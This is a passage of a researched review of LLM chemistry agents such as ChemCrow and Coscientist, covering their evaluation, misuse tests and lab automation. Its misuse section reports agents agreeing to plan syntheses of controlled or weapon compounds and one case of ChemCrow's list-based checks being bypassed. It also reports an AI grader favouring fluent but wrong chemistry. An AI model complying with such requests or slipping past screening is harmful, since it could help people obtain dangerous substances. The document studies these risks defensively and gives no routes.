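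The compound ChemCrow chose absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 away from the target. A miss of about that size is expected from a model with a typical error of 37 nanometres. The team made only one of the 35 candidates, so nobody knows whether the agent's choice was better than a random pick.

Making the chromophore took two reactions, the first a Suzuki coupling like the one Coscientist ran. Both took place in round-bottom flasks, and each product was purified on a silica column. The chemists confirmed the structures by nuclear magnetic resonance and mass spectrometry. The work appears to have been done by hand, unlike the robot runs in a steel reactor. If so, people carried out the only synthesis in the study with more than one step and full purification.

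### Four chemists and an automated grader

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks to see whether the tools helped. They wrote the tasks with expert chemists and divided them into synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. Four chemists rated the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completeness, and said which answer they preferred. The team also had another instance of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, grade the answers in the role of a teacher.

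The team tried to hide from the chemists which system had written each answer by shuffling the order and adding a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary chatbot. It also drew the molecules mentioned in each answer. The molecules in some of GPT-4's answers were difficult to draw because the compound names did not match the reactions described, so the team had to decide what those answers meant. The chemists' judgments of those answers therefore depended partly on the team's interpretation.

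Overall, the chemists preferred ChemCrow to GPT-4 alone, most clearly on the more complex tasks. They rated the two about equally for reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. The two differed mainly in factual accuracy. In an early version of the preprint, with 13 tools and 12 tasks, human graders gave ChemCrow an average of 9.25 out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 4.79 for GPT-4. For completeness, the averages were 9.62 and 6.87.

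GPT-4 alone outperformed ChemCrow only on easy tasks, such as planning the synthesis of DEET or paracetamol. Bran and colleagues attribute this to memorization, since procedures for such compounds are common in GPT-4's training data. ChemCrow was also at a disadvantage on these tasks because its instructions were to prefer tools even where GPT-4 could answer correctly without them.

Success with a famous compound may therefore show little more than recall. This also applies to the robot's synthesis of DEET, for which the chemists preferred GPT-4's unaided answer. That run is evidence that an agent can have a robot carry out a plan, but very weak evidence that it can plan an unfamiliar synthesis. Takemoto's catalyst is a better test of planning. GPT-4 alone proposed a long route that included unnecessary steps and did not lead to the catalyst, while ChemCrow found the one-step synthesis that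 the robot later used.

Even a large difference in scores can be hard to interpret. For atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, ChemCrow proposed buying a compound one reaction away from the finished drug and carrying out that reaction, with materials costing $91. GPT-4 tried to build the molecule from much simpler materials and got the chemistry wrong. ChemCrow's plan was much more useful to someone who wanted a sample, and the human graders rated it highly. But it avoided nearly all the difficult chemistry, because a supplier had already done it. How hard a synthesis is depends on what its maker can buy, so a plan like this offers little help where the late-stage materials are not for sale.

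Unlike the chemists, EvaluatorGPT tended to grade GPT-4 higher. It had instructions to judge only whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thinking was right. For Takemoto's catalyst, it gave the higher grade to GPT-4's failed route, which it said "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues conclude that the grader rewarded fluent, complete-looking answers, and that a model which cannot solve a problem also lacks the knowledge to mark it. An automated grader may therefore overrate the chemistry plans that are most likely to be wrong. A newer model would probably catch more of the errors, and a grader given a correct answer for comparison would have an easier task.

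### Whether the tools or the model deserve the credit

Bran and colleagues concede that anyone with access to the same tools could have run them one by one, "with likely the same result". They add in the supplement that it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the route-planning programs it relies on. Their evaluation compares GPT-4 with and without tools, which measures what the tools add but not what GPT-4 adds. Measuring GPT-4's contribution would require comparing a person using the tools directly with a person using them through ChemCrow.

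The nearest thing to an independent check is a later experiment that changes the model as well as the tools. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, considered ChemCrow's 14 tasks too narrow and tested it on standard sets of chemistry problems. They ran it with two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also tested each model alone. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow with GPT-4o | Claude alone | ChemCrow with Claude |
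|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a reaction's product | 12 | 72 | 22 | 70 |
| Proposing starting materials for a target | 0 | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| School and college chemistry questions | 80.5 | 43.3 | 76.7 | 68.6 |

ChemCrow's success at predicting reaction products came almost entirely from its tools. Adding them raised GPT-4o's score by 60 points, while switching the model inside ChemCrow changed it by only two, or one problem out of 50. The results for proposing starting materials are less clear. Claude got 11 of 50 right with ChemCrow's tools and GPT-4o got only 4, so the model may affect how well an agent uses a tool. Only exact matches with the reference answer counted, so some answers marked wrong may have been workable. Both models scored 42% when Yu and colleagues gave them the improved tools of their own agent, ChemToolAgent.

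On the exam-style questions, by contrast, both models did worse inside ChemCrow than alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question, and that wrong or conflicting output confuses it. A chemist who examined ChemToolAgent's errors found that over 99% of those on the specialised tasks came from the tools, mostly because the predictive models were imperfectly accurate, while over 90% of those on the exam questions were errors of reasoning. These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones may be able to do more of the specialised work without tools.

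Bran and colleagues found the same division of labour when they ran one task five times. The task was to give the products of a reaction under two different catalysts and explain the difference. The tools returned the right products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread the text code for one product as a different kind of molecule and so explained the chemistry wrongly, an error that an expert would probably have noticed.

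The tools supplied the chemistry, and the language model decided how to use them. It chose DEET when the user had asked only for "an insect repellent". It picked the tools, put them in a workable order and converted the output of one into the input of the next. It also corrected procedures until the robot's software passed them. This takes knowledge that many people lack, even though none of it is advanced chemistry. Bran and colleagues point out that many experimental chemists don't have the computing skills to combine such programs, each of which takes time to learn.

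A computational chemist with an account on every service would save time with ChemCrow and could check its reasoning. Someone who has never heard of retrosynthesis could not have run the tools one by one, and may be able to use them only through the agent. That person is also the least able to notice a misread structure or an unsuitable route. Bran and colleagues warn in the preprint that experiments still require thorough laboratory experience, and that non-experts may be unable to judge the results.

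The claim that ChemCrow "lowers barriers for non-experts" is plausible but untested, because the study's human participants were expert chemists who rated finished answers. Even if the claim is true, it concerns only how hard the software is to use. IBM still decided who could use the robot and for which syntheses.

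## What did the authors find when they examined misuse?

Both teams considered how someone could use their agents to cause harm. The Coscientist team asked its agent for compounds it should refuse and counted the refusals. The ChemCrow team built automatic checks into its agent and argued that the agent needed few other precautions for now.

### Eleven requests to Coscientist

Boiko and colleagues reported their study in the April 2023 preprint and called it preliminary. They took their test compounds from Schedules I and II of the US Controlled Substances Act, the two most restrictive of its five categories, and from a list of known chemical weapon agents. They asked Coscientist to synthesise the compounds and recorded whether it refused or planned the synthesis. The team did not test any of the plans in a laboratory.

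The eleven prompts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Refused at once | 2 |
| Refused after a web search | 5 |
| Proposed a synthesis, then looked in the documentation for how to run it | 4 |

The agent responded to 36% of the prompts with proposals, four in all, a rate the team called "alarming". The refusals worried the team even more, because they seemed to depend largely on the agent recognising the names of known compounds.

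The agent started work on nine of the eleven requests but stopped on five of them after reading more about the substance. Web pages about a controlled substance often mention its legal status, so the search tool seems to have made the agent more cautious. The same tool had also improved GPT-4's plans for ordinary compounds such as aspirin.

### What four out of eleven can support

With so few prompts, chance could have changed the result a great deal. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with an observed one. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

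(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (4/11), n is the number of prompts (11), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 15% to 65%, so the data are consistent with an agent that answers one such request in six or one that answers three in five.

Even this wide range means little, because the formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of some larger set of requests, and the team chose the compounds itself. Choosing only the most notorious compounds would probably have produced more refusals, and choosing obscure ones fewer. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, as it did when choosing ingredients for the coupling reactions, so the same eleven prompts might have given a different count if run again.

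The count also doesn't show whether the agent would accept harmless requests. All eleven prompts concerned controlled compounds, so an agent that refused every request, including one for aspirin, would have got a perfect score. A refusal that follows a search may also come too late, if the agent has already passed on something useful. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a later refusal test, includes benign targets and counts such partial disclosures separately.

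A refusal is sometimes the wrong response. Licensed companies legally make some Schedule II medicines, and Coscientist had no way to find out who was asking.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that an agent built on the leading commercial model of early 2023 would sometimes agree to plan the synthesis of a controlled compound. One clear case would have been enough, and the team found four. However, developers can change how readily a model refuses by retraining it, so the 36% figure is not an estimate for any model in use today.

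### Willingness and ability

The count measures the agent's willingness to attempt a request, not its ability to produce a plan that is chemically correct and detailed enough to follow. Boiko and colleagues graded the plans for seven ordinary compounds on a scale from 1 to 5, but in presenting the results they report no check of the chemistry in the four proposals. Those proposals could have scored anywhere on that scale.

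The proposed routes may have been wrong, because a confident proposal from an agent of that period was weak evidence that a route would work. The same preprint includes a plan for aspartame that would have produced a different compound. The chemists who graded ChemCrow's tasks also found that GPT-4's fluent, complete-looking answers often contained false chemistry.

The two quantities combine by multiplication:

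share of requests that get a correct plan = share answered × share of those answers that are correct

The agent made proposals for four of the eleven prompts and refused the other seven. It therefore gave correct plans for at most 36% of the prompts, and for fewer if any of the four proposals were wrong. It might have been able to give more, but nobody knows what it would have written if it had not refused.

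| | The agent could produce a correct plan | The agent could not |
|---|---|---|
| It answers | The user gets real help | The user gets a faulty plan, which may cause an accident |
| It refuses | The user gets no help as long as the refusal holds | The user loses nothing of value |

The eleven prompts show how often the agent refused, but not whether it could have carried out the requests it refused. If the agent is capable, a failure of the safeguard matters much more.

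*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, calls a high refusal rate a "weak check" for a similar reason. The rate describes how an agent behaved on the tested requests, not what it can do when it works through a task with its tools. The survey also cites 2024 experiments in which web-browsing agents attempted harmful tasks that the same models refused in an ordinary chat. This supports the Coscientist team's decision to test the whole agent. But their preprint gives no results for GPT-4 alone on the same eleven prompts, so it does not show whether the tools made the model more or less likely to comply.

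In the four cases it did not refuse, the agent went on from the chemistry to look up how to run the procedure on the equipment, as it would have for any other request. This is a sign that it was willing to carry out the procedure, not that it was able to. The study did not address whether a robot could have completed the work.

### The team's recommendations

Boiko and colleagues ended the preprint with four recommendations. They wanted specialists to review potentially sensitive experiments and oversee what the agent does in the physical world. They suggested adding a machine-learning model to flag potentially harmful structures before the agent receives them, since the agent was worse at recognising new harmful compounds than known ones. They advised developers to keep the agent's sources of information accurate and up to date, and to protect the system with encryption and access controls.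 They also called on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to put the strongest possible effort into safety, and on physical scientists to help these companies develop safeguards.

Human review works well against accidents because an honest user wants to hear about mistakes, but it works against misuse only if the reviewer is someone other than the user. In a cloud laboratory, the provider can refuse a job even if the agent has agreed to do it. This is one reason to take seriously the team's view that fully monitored cloud laboratories are a "safer choice" than machines that are simply connected to the internet.

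The team based this view on the screening, monitoring and control systems that major providers have in place, but did not test those systems. It also had links to the industry, as Carnegie Mellon was building its own cloud laboratory and Ben Kline of Emerald Cloud Lab co-authored the *Nature* article. The argument for a second party with the power to refuse does not depend on these links, but only evidence from the providers could show how well they use that power.

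A filter for harmful structures has a different problem. Nearly all requests are harmless, so most of the requests it flags may be harmless too. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag about 500 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones, so only about one flag in 550 would be correct. These rates are invented, but any filter for rare events has this problem to some degree. A developer can block every flagged request, which would frustrate many legitimate users, or have people review the flags, which takes time and expertise.

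### What changed in the *Nature* article

In the peer-reviewed version, Boiko and colleagues moved the misuse study to the supplementary information, and the main text mentions only that the supplement contains "a brief dual-use study". The main text omits the 36% figure and the list of recommendations, and has a short general paragraph on responsible use instead. They also changed the preprint's "substantial concerns" about safety to "potential concerns".

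The team had not abandoned its position, however. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the supplement still contains the team's statement that they "strongly believe that guardrails must be put in place". MacKnight and Gomes, who both worked on Coscientist, co-wrote that later article.

The team tightened its terms for releasing the code. In the preprint, it had said it would release the data, code and prompts with later versions of the work. In the *Nature* article, it put off full release until the US had developed regulations for AI and its scientific applications. The article names no law or rule, so it is unclear what would meet the condition. In October 2023, two months before publication, the White House had directed federal agencies by executive order to develop ways of evaluating AI systems. As Pannu and colleagues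 note, the next administration revoked that order in January 2025.

Withholding the code probably gave only limited protection. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that others can reproduce the outcomes with agent-building frameworks under active development. The lack of code would have slowed an experienced programmer somewhat, and might have stopped someone without programming skills, at least until easier tools appeared.

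The decision also made safety research harder. Outside researchers could not use the original system to repeat the eleven prompts, add benign requests for comparison or test more compounds. They could do this with a rebuilt version, but any difference in the results might come from the new code or a newer GPT-4.

### ChemCrow's automatic checks

Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow's main safeguards into the agent. When a user asks for a synthesis, two checks run automatically. The first compares the target with the OPCW's three Schedules and with a list of weapons precursors from the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. If the target is on any of these lists, the agent stops immediately. The second checks whether the target is classified as an explosive under the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme for classifying chemical hazards, and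 returns a warning or an error if it is.

If a target is not on the weapons lists, the first check also calculates its similarity to each compound that is. The software treats each molecule as a set of small structural fragments and divides the number of fragments two molecules share by the number of distinct fragments in the pair, a measure called Tanimoto similarity. If two molecules have 10 and 14 fragments and share 8, their similarity is 8/(10 + 14 − 8) = 0.5. The tool gives a warning when the highest similarity is above a set threshold.

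This is a simple version of the filter that the Coscientist team recommended for new compounds. It goes beyond recognising names, but structural resemblance is only a rough guide to danger, because similar molecules may differ greatly in toxicity and very different ones may both be poisonous. A warning is a sensible response to a resemblance, since an automatic stop would block a good deal of harmless chemistry.

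A third tool writes a safety summary from PubChem, a public database. The summary covers dangers to the person handling the compound, official hazard classifications, environmental risks and whether the compound is a known controlled chemical. Where the database has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap but must note that it has done so. These additions are only as reliable as GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry, and the tools were supposed to make up for the gaps in that knowledge.

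Bran and colleagues illustrate ChemCrow's checks with two requests. The first, for paracetamol, passes, and the answer includes advice on safe handling. The second involves a controlled chemical, and the agent stops with a warning that proposing compounds with similar properties would be illegal and unethical. These examples show what the checks are meant to do, but the article gives no success rate over a larger set of requests, so there is no figure to compare with Coscientist's seven refusals out of eleven.

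*Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports an outside test in which ChemCrow, despite its checks, helped to plan the synthesis of a controlled drug. This single case does not give a failure rate, but it shows that a list-based check protects only against what its lists and rules cover. In biology, Pannu and colleagues similarly argue that lists of dangerous pathogens are easy to follow but adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. They argue that evaluations of AI should focus on capabilities instead.

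Most of the ChemCrow paper's discussion of risk concerns accidents rather than malice. Laboratories normally admit only trained people, whereas an agent may give instructions to anyone who can type a request. The team also discusses faulty reasoning and intellectual property disputes. They advise users to check the agent's answers against published literature and expert opinion, which a trained chemist can do more easily than a beginner.

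### Whether combining the tools adds risk

In the journal version, but not in the October 2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues write that "extensive mitigation strategies are not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using its open-source tools individually. They add that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks.

The claim rests on the sound principle that a system should be judged by the risk it adds to what people can already do. Pannu and colleagues likewise recommend asking how much a model adds to the risks of existing technologies such as search engines. By that standard, the case for ChemCrow was good, because a chemist with access to the same programs could probably have got the same results without it. Its route planner came from an existing IBM service that anyone could register for. The agent's automatic checks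 may even have made it safer than some of the tools on their own, and it could make physical samples only through a robot that IBM controlled.

However, this argument conflicts with Bran and colleagues' other claim, that the agent lowers barriers for non-experts. If it does so for harmless projects, it may also do so for harmful ones. Both claims can be true only if they concern different users. Comparing the agent with the separate tools doesn't show how much it would help a beginner who could not have used those tools.

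The ChemCrow study did not measure how much risk the combination adds for such users. Pannu and colleagues found a similar gap in research on biological risks, where none of the small studies they knew of had assessed how "stacking" language models, specialised AI models and robots changes the danger. The claim that the risks are similar is therefore a judgment rather than a measured result, though a reasonable one for experts.

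It also applies only to ChemCrow as it was then. The team designed the agent so that developers could easily add tools by describing them in ordinary language, and it published a version of the code, so somebody else could add a tool that changes the risk without the team knowing. The condition for reconsidering covers only new tools, although a new language model may matter just as much. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ChemCrow was better at proposing starting materials with Claude than with GPT-4o. A safety assessment of an agent needs repeating when its model changes, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

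The two groups also disagreed about openness. Bran and colleagues wanted safeguards that would still allow "open and transparent science", so that other researchers could examine and comment on the work. The Coscientist team considered its full code too risky to publish. Each decision fits the group's estimate of what its agent added. If combining a language model with chemistry tools adds little, publishing the agent does little harm, and withholding it makes sense only if the combination would help someone with harmful aims.

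### Safety analyses of later agents

Later papers put more emphasis on what an agent is allowed to do. Li and colleagues argue that an agent's risk depends on its authority to act, whether its actions can be undone, which substances and equipment it can affect, and what would follow from a mistake. By these criteria, an agent that only writes plans poses a different risk from one that can start a reactor, even if both use the same model and refuse the same requests.

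*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends separating capability from permission, so that the language model can propose an action but other parts of the system decide whether it goes ahead. The proposed controls include identity checks, limits on the available chemicals, a list of permitted actions, limits built into the hardware and an emergency stop that works independently of the model. The review also warns against relying on one generative model to approve another's output. The ChemCrow results support this warning, since EvaluatorGPT, the model used as a grader, often rated fluent answers with wrong chemistry higher.

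*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals before any experimental planning begins. The check resembles ChemCrow's, with drug and other regulatory schedules included alongside weapons precursors. The framework also covers what happens after a request has passed. In one incident it describes, an AI-directed synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the target. The system could not tell the two apart, carried on with the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The experiment failed without injuring anyone, but no check on the original request could have prevented the failure.

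Some developers limit the agent's role from the start. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent chose and ordered measurements, analysed the results and ranked reaction conditions, within limits approved in advance. In a future version, the agent would also choose the next condition to prepare, but an operator or approved automation would still prepare it. The developers suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before anyone approves the limits. This design makes the agent's willingness to help with harmful requests less important, because it has no authority to carry them out even if it agrees. The design doesn't prevent the agent from giving written advice that a user could follow elsewhere.

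Other discussions are more general. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) presents a specialised chemistry model and acknowledges that people could misuse such systems to make toxic or illicit substances. It suggests that security experts could try to elicit harmful outputs and that developers could publish guidelines for appropriate use. In *Looking back and to the future*, Hocky and White (2025) leave safety out of their review of language models in chemistry, although White was one of ChemCrow's developers. They describe automated laboratory research as "for now limited to a few examples", so few of these controls can have had much use outside research projects.

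## Do agents cope with longer, less familiar or less prepared chemistry?

Each robot run by Coscientist or ChemCrow involved a single reaction of a well-known type, and people supplied the materials. Chemistry gets harder when a synthesis has more steps, when its reactions have little published precedent, or when people prepare less in advance. Researchers can study these difficulties openly with harmless compounds. If an agent succeeds less often as benign chemistry gets harder, its success with easy compounds is poor evidence that it could make a hazardous compound that is harder to synthesize.

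Researchers have since built agents for developing a synthesis from start to finish, for running robots as a team and for purifying products. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, which lists these systems, cautions that an agent's involvement does not mean that it prepared the samples or ran the whole experimental cycle. Readers therefore need to know what people did before they can judge any claim of success.

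### How errors add up over a long procedure

If each step of a procedure works with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps work with probability pⁿ. The table gives the chance of completing a whole procedure at three levels of reliability:

| Steps | 95% per step | 98% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 12 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| 30 | 21% | 55% | 74% |

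An agent with a hypothetical reliability of 95% per step would do almost as well over four steps as one with 99%, but would succeed less than a third as often over 30 steps.

Yields multiply in the same way. If each of 12 consecutive reactions has a respectable 80% yield, only 7% of the possible product is left at the end (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). A long synthesis can therefore fail for lack of material even when every reaction works.

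The result of such a calculation depends on what counts as a step. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles that glow when light falls on them. Its agent wrote a program of 236 commands for a liquid handler, which filled a 96-well plate with mixtures that varied in acidity and ingredient proportions. A robotic arm then moved the plate through 19 stages. It took the plate to a sealing machine, changed its grip at a holder and loaded the plate into an instrument that kept it warm and measured its light for eight hours.

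If each stage and command worked 95% of the time, the arm would get through all 19 stages 38% of the time, and the liquid handler would complete all 236 commands about once in 180,000 attempts. Each operation would have to work 99.7% of the time to give an even chance of finishing all 255. Simple operations such as drawing up liquid must be far more reliable than 95%, or liquid handlers would be unusable. The calculation is more informative for steps with a real chance of failure, such as fitting a plate into a narrow slot or running an untested reaction.

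The quantum-dot experiment used a short reaction sequence. The ingredients reacted in the wells under gentle heat, and the system did not have to purify a product and use it in a second reaction. Such experiments are good evidence that agents can now manage long sequences of physical operations, but they provide almost no evidence about long sequences of reactions.

Machines could carry out some long syntheses well before language models existed. The history of the field in *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes Merrifield's automated synthesiser of the 1960s, which made peptides, or chains of amino acids. A peptide synthesiser repeats the same few operations for every link in the chain, so engineers can perfect those operations once. Making most small molecules doesn't involve such repetition. Each reaction in a 12-step synthesis may need its own solvent, temperature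 and purification method, and a machine that is reliable at one reaction may fail at the next.

### When an agent can detect and repair errors

The formula pⁿ assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that a single failure ruins the procedure. Neither assumption holds if the agent can notice an error and correct it. Suppose that a step works with probability p, that the agent detects a share d of its failures, and that it repairs a share r of those it detects. Then:

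effective reliability = p + (1 − p) × d × r

If each step has a 95% chance (p) of working on the first try, and the agent detects 80% of failures and repairs 75% of those, the effective reliability per step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.98. The chance of completing 30 steps rises from 21% to 55%, even though steps fail on the first try as often as before.

Undetected errors do more damage because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the first reaction gives the wrong compound, the final product will be wrong even if the robot carries out every other instruction correctly. Some errors can't be undone even when they are detected. A robot can pick up a dropped weight and try again, but it has to remake a spoiled mixture from whatever material is left.

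Steps may also share a cause of failure, such as a misadjusted instrument or chemistry that the agent understands badly. If an agent's steps are 99% reliable in half of its syntheses and 91% reliable in the other half, the average is still 95%, but the agent completes 74% of the 30-step procedures in the first half and only 6% in the second. The overall rate is 40%, almost twice the 21% that the simple formula gives. This rate would be a poor guide to any particular synthesis, and the agent's record on the easy half would greatly overstate its success on the hard half.

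Bai and colleagues built error recovery into their robots' skills. To place a plate in a tight fixture, for example, a robot may lower it until its sensors detect contact, shift it sideways, and continue once the force drops. At first, an agent worked out such actions by trial and error, writing new code and examining the result each time, but this was too slow for a chemical workflow. Once a method works repeatedly, the agent saves it as an ordinary program with instructions for recovering from expected problems. The language model takes over again only if something happens that the program does not cover. Most steps therefore run without it, which probably makes them more reliable as well as faster.

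Repair also requires the agent to base its next action on what actually happened. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark of robotic laboratory work, tests this with tasks such as reaching a target weight of 200 grams. If the balance reads 150 grams, the robot should add 50. If a weight misses the pan, the reading stays the same and the robot has to try again. Some of the systems tested were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They sometimes chose the wrong weight but moved it successfully. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. It was also slow to decide what to do.

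With ten trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the completion rate runs from 49% to 94%, so the test gives only a rough idea of reliability. It does show that errors in decision and errors in movement can occur separately, so a better language model would not necessarily reduce the number of dropped weights.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes an agent that used a real instrument to compare ways of making an organic dye in 28 small wells. The agent flagged two wells as possible failed sample transfers and measured one of them again, but neither well gave usable data. It controlled only the measurements, so it could not repair the failures by preparing fresh samples.

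Agents also sometimes detect a problem and ignore it. In an example Liu and colleagues give from *Crucible*, a model had to identify a molecule from measurements. A tool reported that the model's leading candidate had the wrong molecular formula, but the model still ranked it first, above a candidate with the right one. Seven other tasks required a molecule that could not exist under the stated rules, and the correct answer was to say so. Across 14 models, agents proposed a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that the rules "cannot be satisfied". An agent that detects a problem but ignores it has a high d and a low r in the formula above.

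### How much people still prepare

Bai and colleagues aim to remove some of the preparation that earlier systems needed. Automated laboratories can normally run only the procedures engineers built them to run. In their system, the user supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the room, the identity of the devices and any existing software interfaces. The agent builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory, and uses it to plan movements before the real robots try them. It then writes any missing programs.

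In one test, the robot had to load a plate into a liquid chromatography instrument designed for human hands. This meant releasing a spring-loaded lock, pulling out a drawer, judging how far it had opened and placing the plate to within a millimetre. The agent worked out how to do this in the simulation and then improved the method on the real instrument. People rarely write such details down, so this is some evidence that agents can acquire a kind of tacit knowledge through practice. However, the test involved handling equipment, not judging how a reaction is going.

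For the quantum dots, a person provided the initial information and approved the plan. The agent read the state of the equipment, adapted the requested chemistry to it, and tested its program in a simulator before running it. The liquid handler, sealing machine and measuring instrument were already in the laboratory. Some of the system's more ambitious abilities have less support from physical experiments. Bai and colleagues showed several robots working together across linked workstations, but only in simulation, and experts supervised an agent that developed procedures for a separate flow-chemistry platform.

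Another way to reduce preparation is to let the agent read published procedures itself. *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a system that does this using "chemputation", the programming of chemical robots in a universal symbolic language. The system extracts a procedure and its analytical data from a document, translates the procedure into this language, simulates it for the available hardware, and has a robot carry it out. The aim is to check whether published syntheses work, which otherwise takes a lot of human labour because written procedures can be ambiguous or wrong. Such a system removes the need for a person to turn prose into code, but it still starts from a synthesis that someone else has developed.

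Chen and colleagues had their agent optimise an electrochemical treatment for removing the colour from water containing a dye, in a laboratory with conventional instruments and a two-armed robot. The treatment had more than 200 million possible combinations of settings. The agent planned each round, the robot carried it out, and a Bayesian optimisation program proposed the next settings. Chen and colleagues report that this cycle ran without human intervention. Over 15 rounds, the share of light that passed through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%.

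Chemists can convert such figures into concentrations because the amount of dye is proportional to the negative logarithm of the share of light that gets through. This logarithm fell from 0.086 to 0.0013, a reduction of 98.5%. The measurement shows how much colour disappeared but not, by itself, what the dye turned into. The experiment is good evidence of sustained operation without help, but weaker evidence about synthesis, because the goal was to destroy a compound and the conditions came from a standard statistical method.

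In the dye-making experiment, people kept more control. The agent proposed comparing six oxidant systems at four strengths, and chemists reviewed the design. A researcher also had to switch on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent then worked within limits approved in advance for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells for measurement and analysing 16 results.

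| | Quantum dots | Dye synthesis | Dye removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Bai and colleagues | *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* | Chen and colleagues |
| Task | Make particles under varied conditions | Find the best oxidant for a known reaction | Clear a dye from water |
| Main human contribution | Gave initial information and approved the plan | Reviewed the design, set and changed the limits | Built the laboratory and chose the process |
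| Outcome | Fluorescent material in the wells | One oxidant clearly better than the rest | 98.5% less dye than after the first round |
| Check | Light absorbed and emitted over eight hours | Three chemists and a pure reference sample | Light passing through the water |

The dye synthesis had the strongest check. Three organic chemists independently reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the team made a pure sample of the dye, which matched the agent's result in the same instrument. The quantum-dot evidence was less direct. Bai and colleagues call the change in light from the brightest well "consistent with" the growth of the particles.

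These experiments needed much less instruction during the work than Coscientist or ChemCrow did, but people still chose the goals, stocked the laboratories and decided what the agents could use. *LabEvolver* (2026) presents an agent that improves its laboratory work from physical experience. The paper's main stated limitation is that the agent relies on skills and safety rules designed by people, which may not cover new operations or new kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems that separate planning from execution. The planner cannot see a spill or a broken instrument and the robot cannot reason about one, so the experiment typically fails or needs a person.

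### Unfamiliar reactions

None of these three experiments was a severe test of unfamiliar chemistry. The reaction that made the dye was known, although the team believes that nobody had run this comparison in a self-driving laboratory. The quantum-dot work cited earlier studies of similar particles. ChemCrow's light-absorbing molecule was new, but standard reactions produced it.

The dye experiment still shows how an agent can go wrong when it has no published answer to copy. Two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all of the starting material but produced far less dye than the best one, so an agent that judged success by starting material consumed would have chosen badly. This agent measured the dye itself. In the weakest samples, it also noticed signs of an impurity in the dye signal and reported those amounts as upper limits. However, the team ran each condition in only one well, and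 three of the oxidant systems gave results too similar to rank.

*Crucible* covers a wider range of chemistry, using simulators and recorded data in place of a laboratory. The best overall score was 0.545 out of 1, for GLM-5.3, although the leading closed models, which Liu and colleagues did not test, might have done better. The best scores on individual tasks differ greatly:

| Task | Best score | What counts as correct |
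|---|---|---|
| Turn a written procedure into a detailed protocol | 0.715 | Partial credit for each correct part |
| Identify a molecule from measurements | 0.587 | First answer has the right connections between atoms |
| Choose reaction conditions | 0.453 | All ingredients match, temperature within 10°C |
| Plan a route to a target | 0.310 | Published route is among up to ten proposals |
| Predict a yield | 0.260 | Within 10 percentage points |

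The models did best when they had a procedure to follow and worst when they had to work out the chemistry themselves. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the protocol task gives partial credit and most of the others do not. The route-planning task is also stricter than real chemistry, since it accepts only the route in a patent. Liu and colleagues found that two DeepSeek models lost more credit for differing from the patent than for proposing unusable routes. The low route-planning score therefore understates how many of the routes might work.

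The results for predicting yields are harder to explain away. The best model only matched a program that gives the same answer every time. In one case, GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% after labelling as "speculative" the possibility that an additive might disable the palladium catalyst. The measured yield was 0.5%. Of the models' 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20%, only one was within 10 percentage points of the measured figure. The models may have learned to overestimate yields from journals, which publish far more successful reactions than failed ones. An agent with the same bias would be slow to abandon a route that looks good in theory, and with unfamiliar chemistry there is less published evidence to correct the bias.

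Tools help with these tasks but do not solve them. Without tools, GLM-5.3's score fell from 0.545 to 0.239, and every other model also did much worse. The models that scored highest with tools generally gained the most from them, which suggests that better general models will get more out of the same chemistry software.

As in Coscientist's optimisation game, the published answers may have been in the models' training data. *ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem with a simulator in which researchers can change a hidden law of its chemistry while keeping the task, instruments and permitted actions the same. An agent that relies on remembered facts should do badly under the changed law, while one that learns from its own measurements should adapt. The simulator records every failed operation and can replay an experiment exactly, so researchers can see where two runs began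 to differ.

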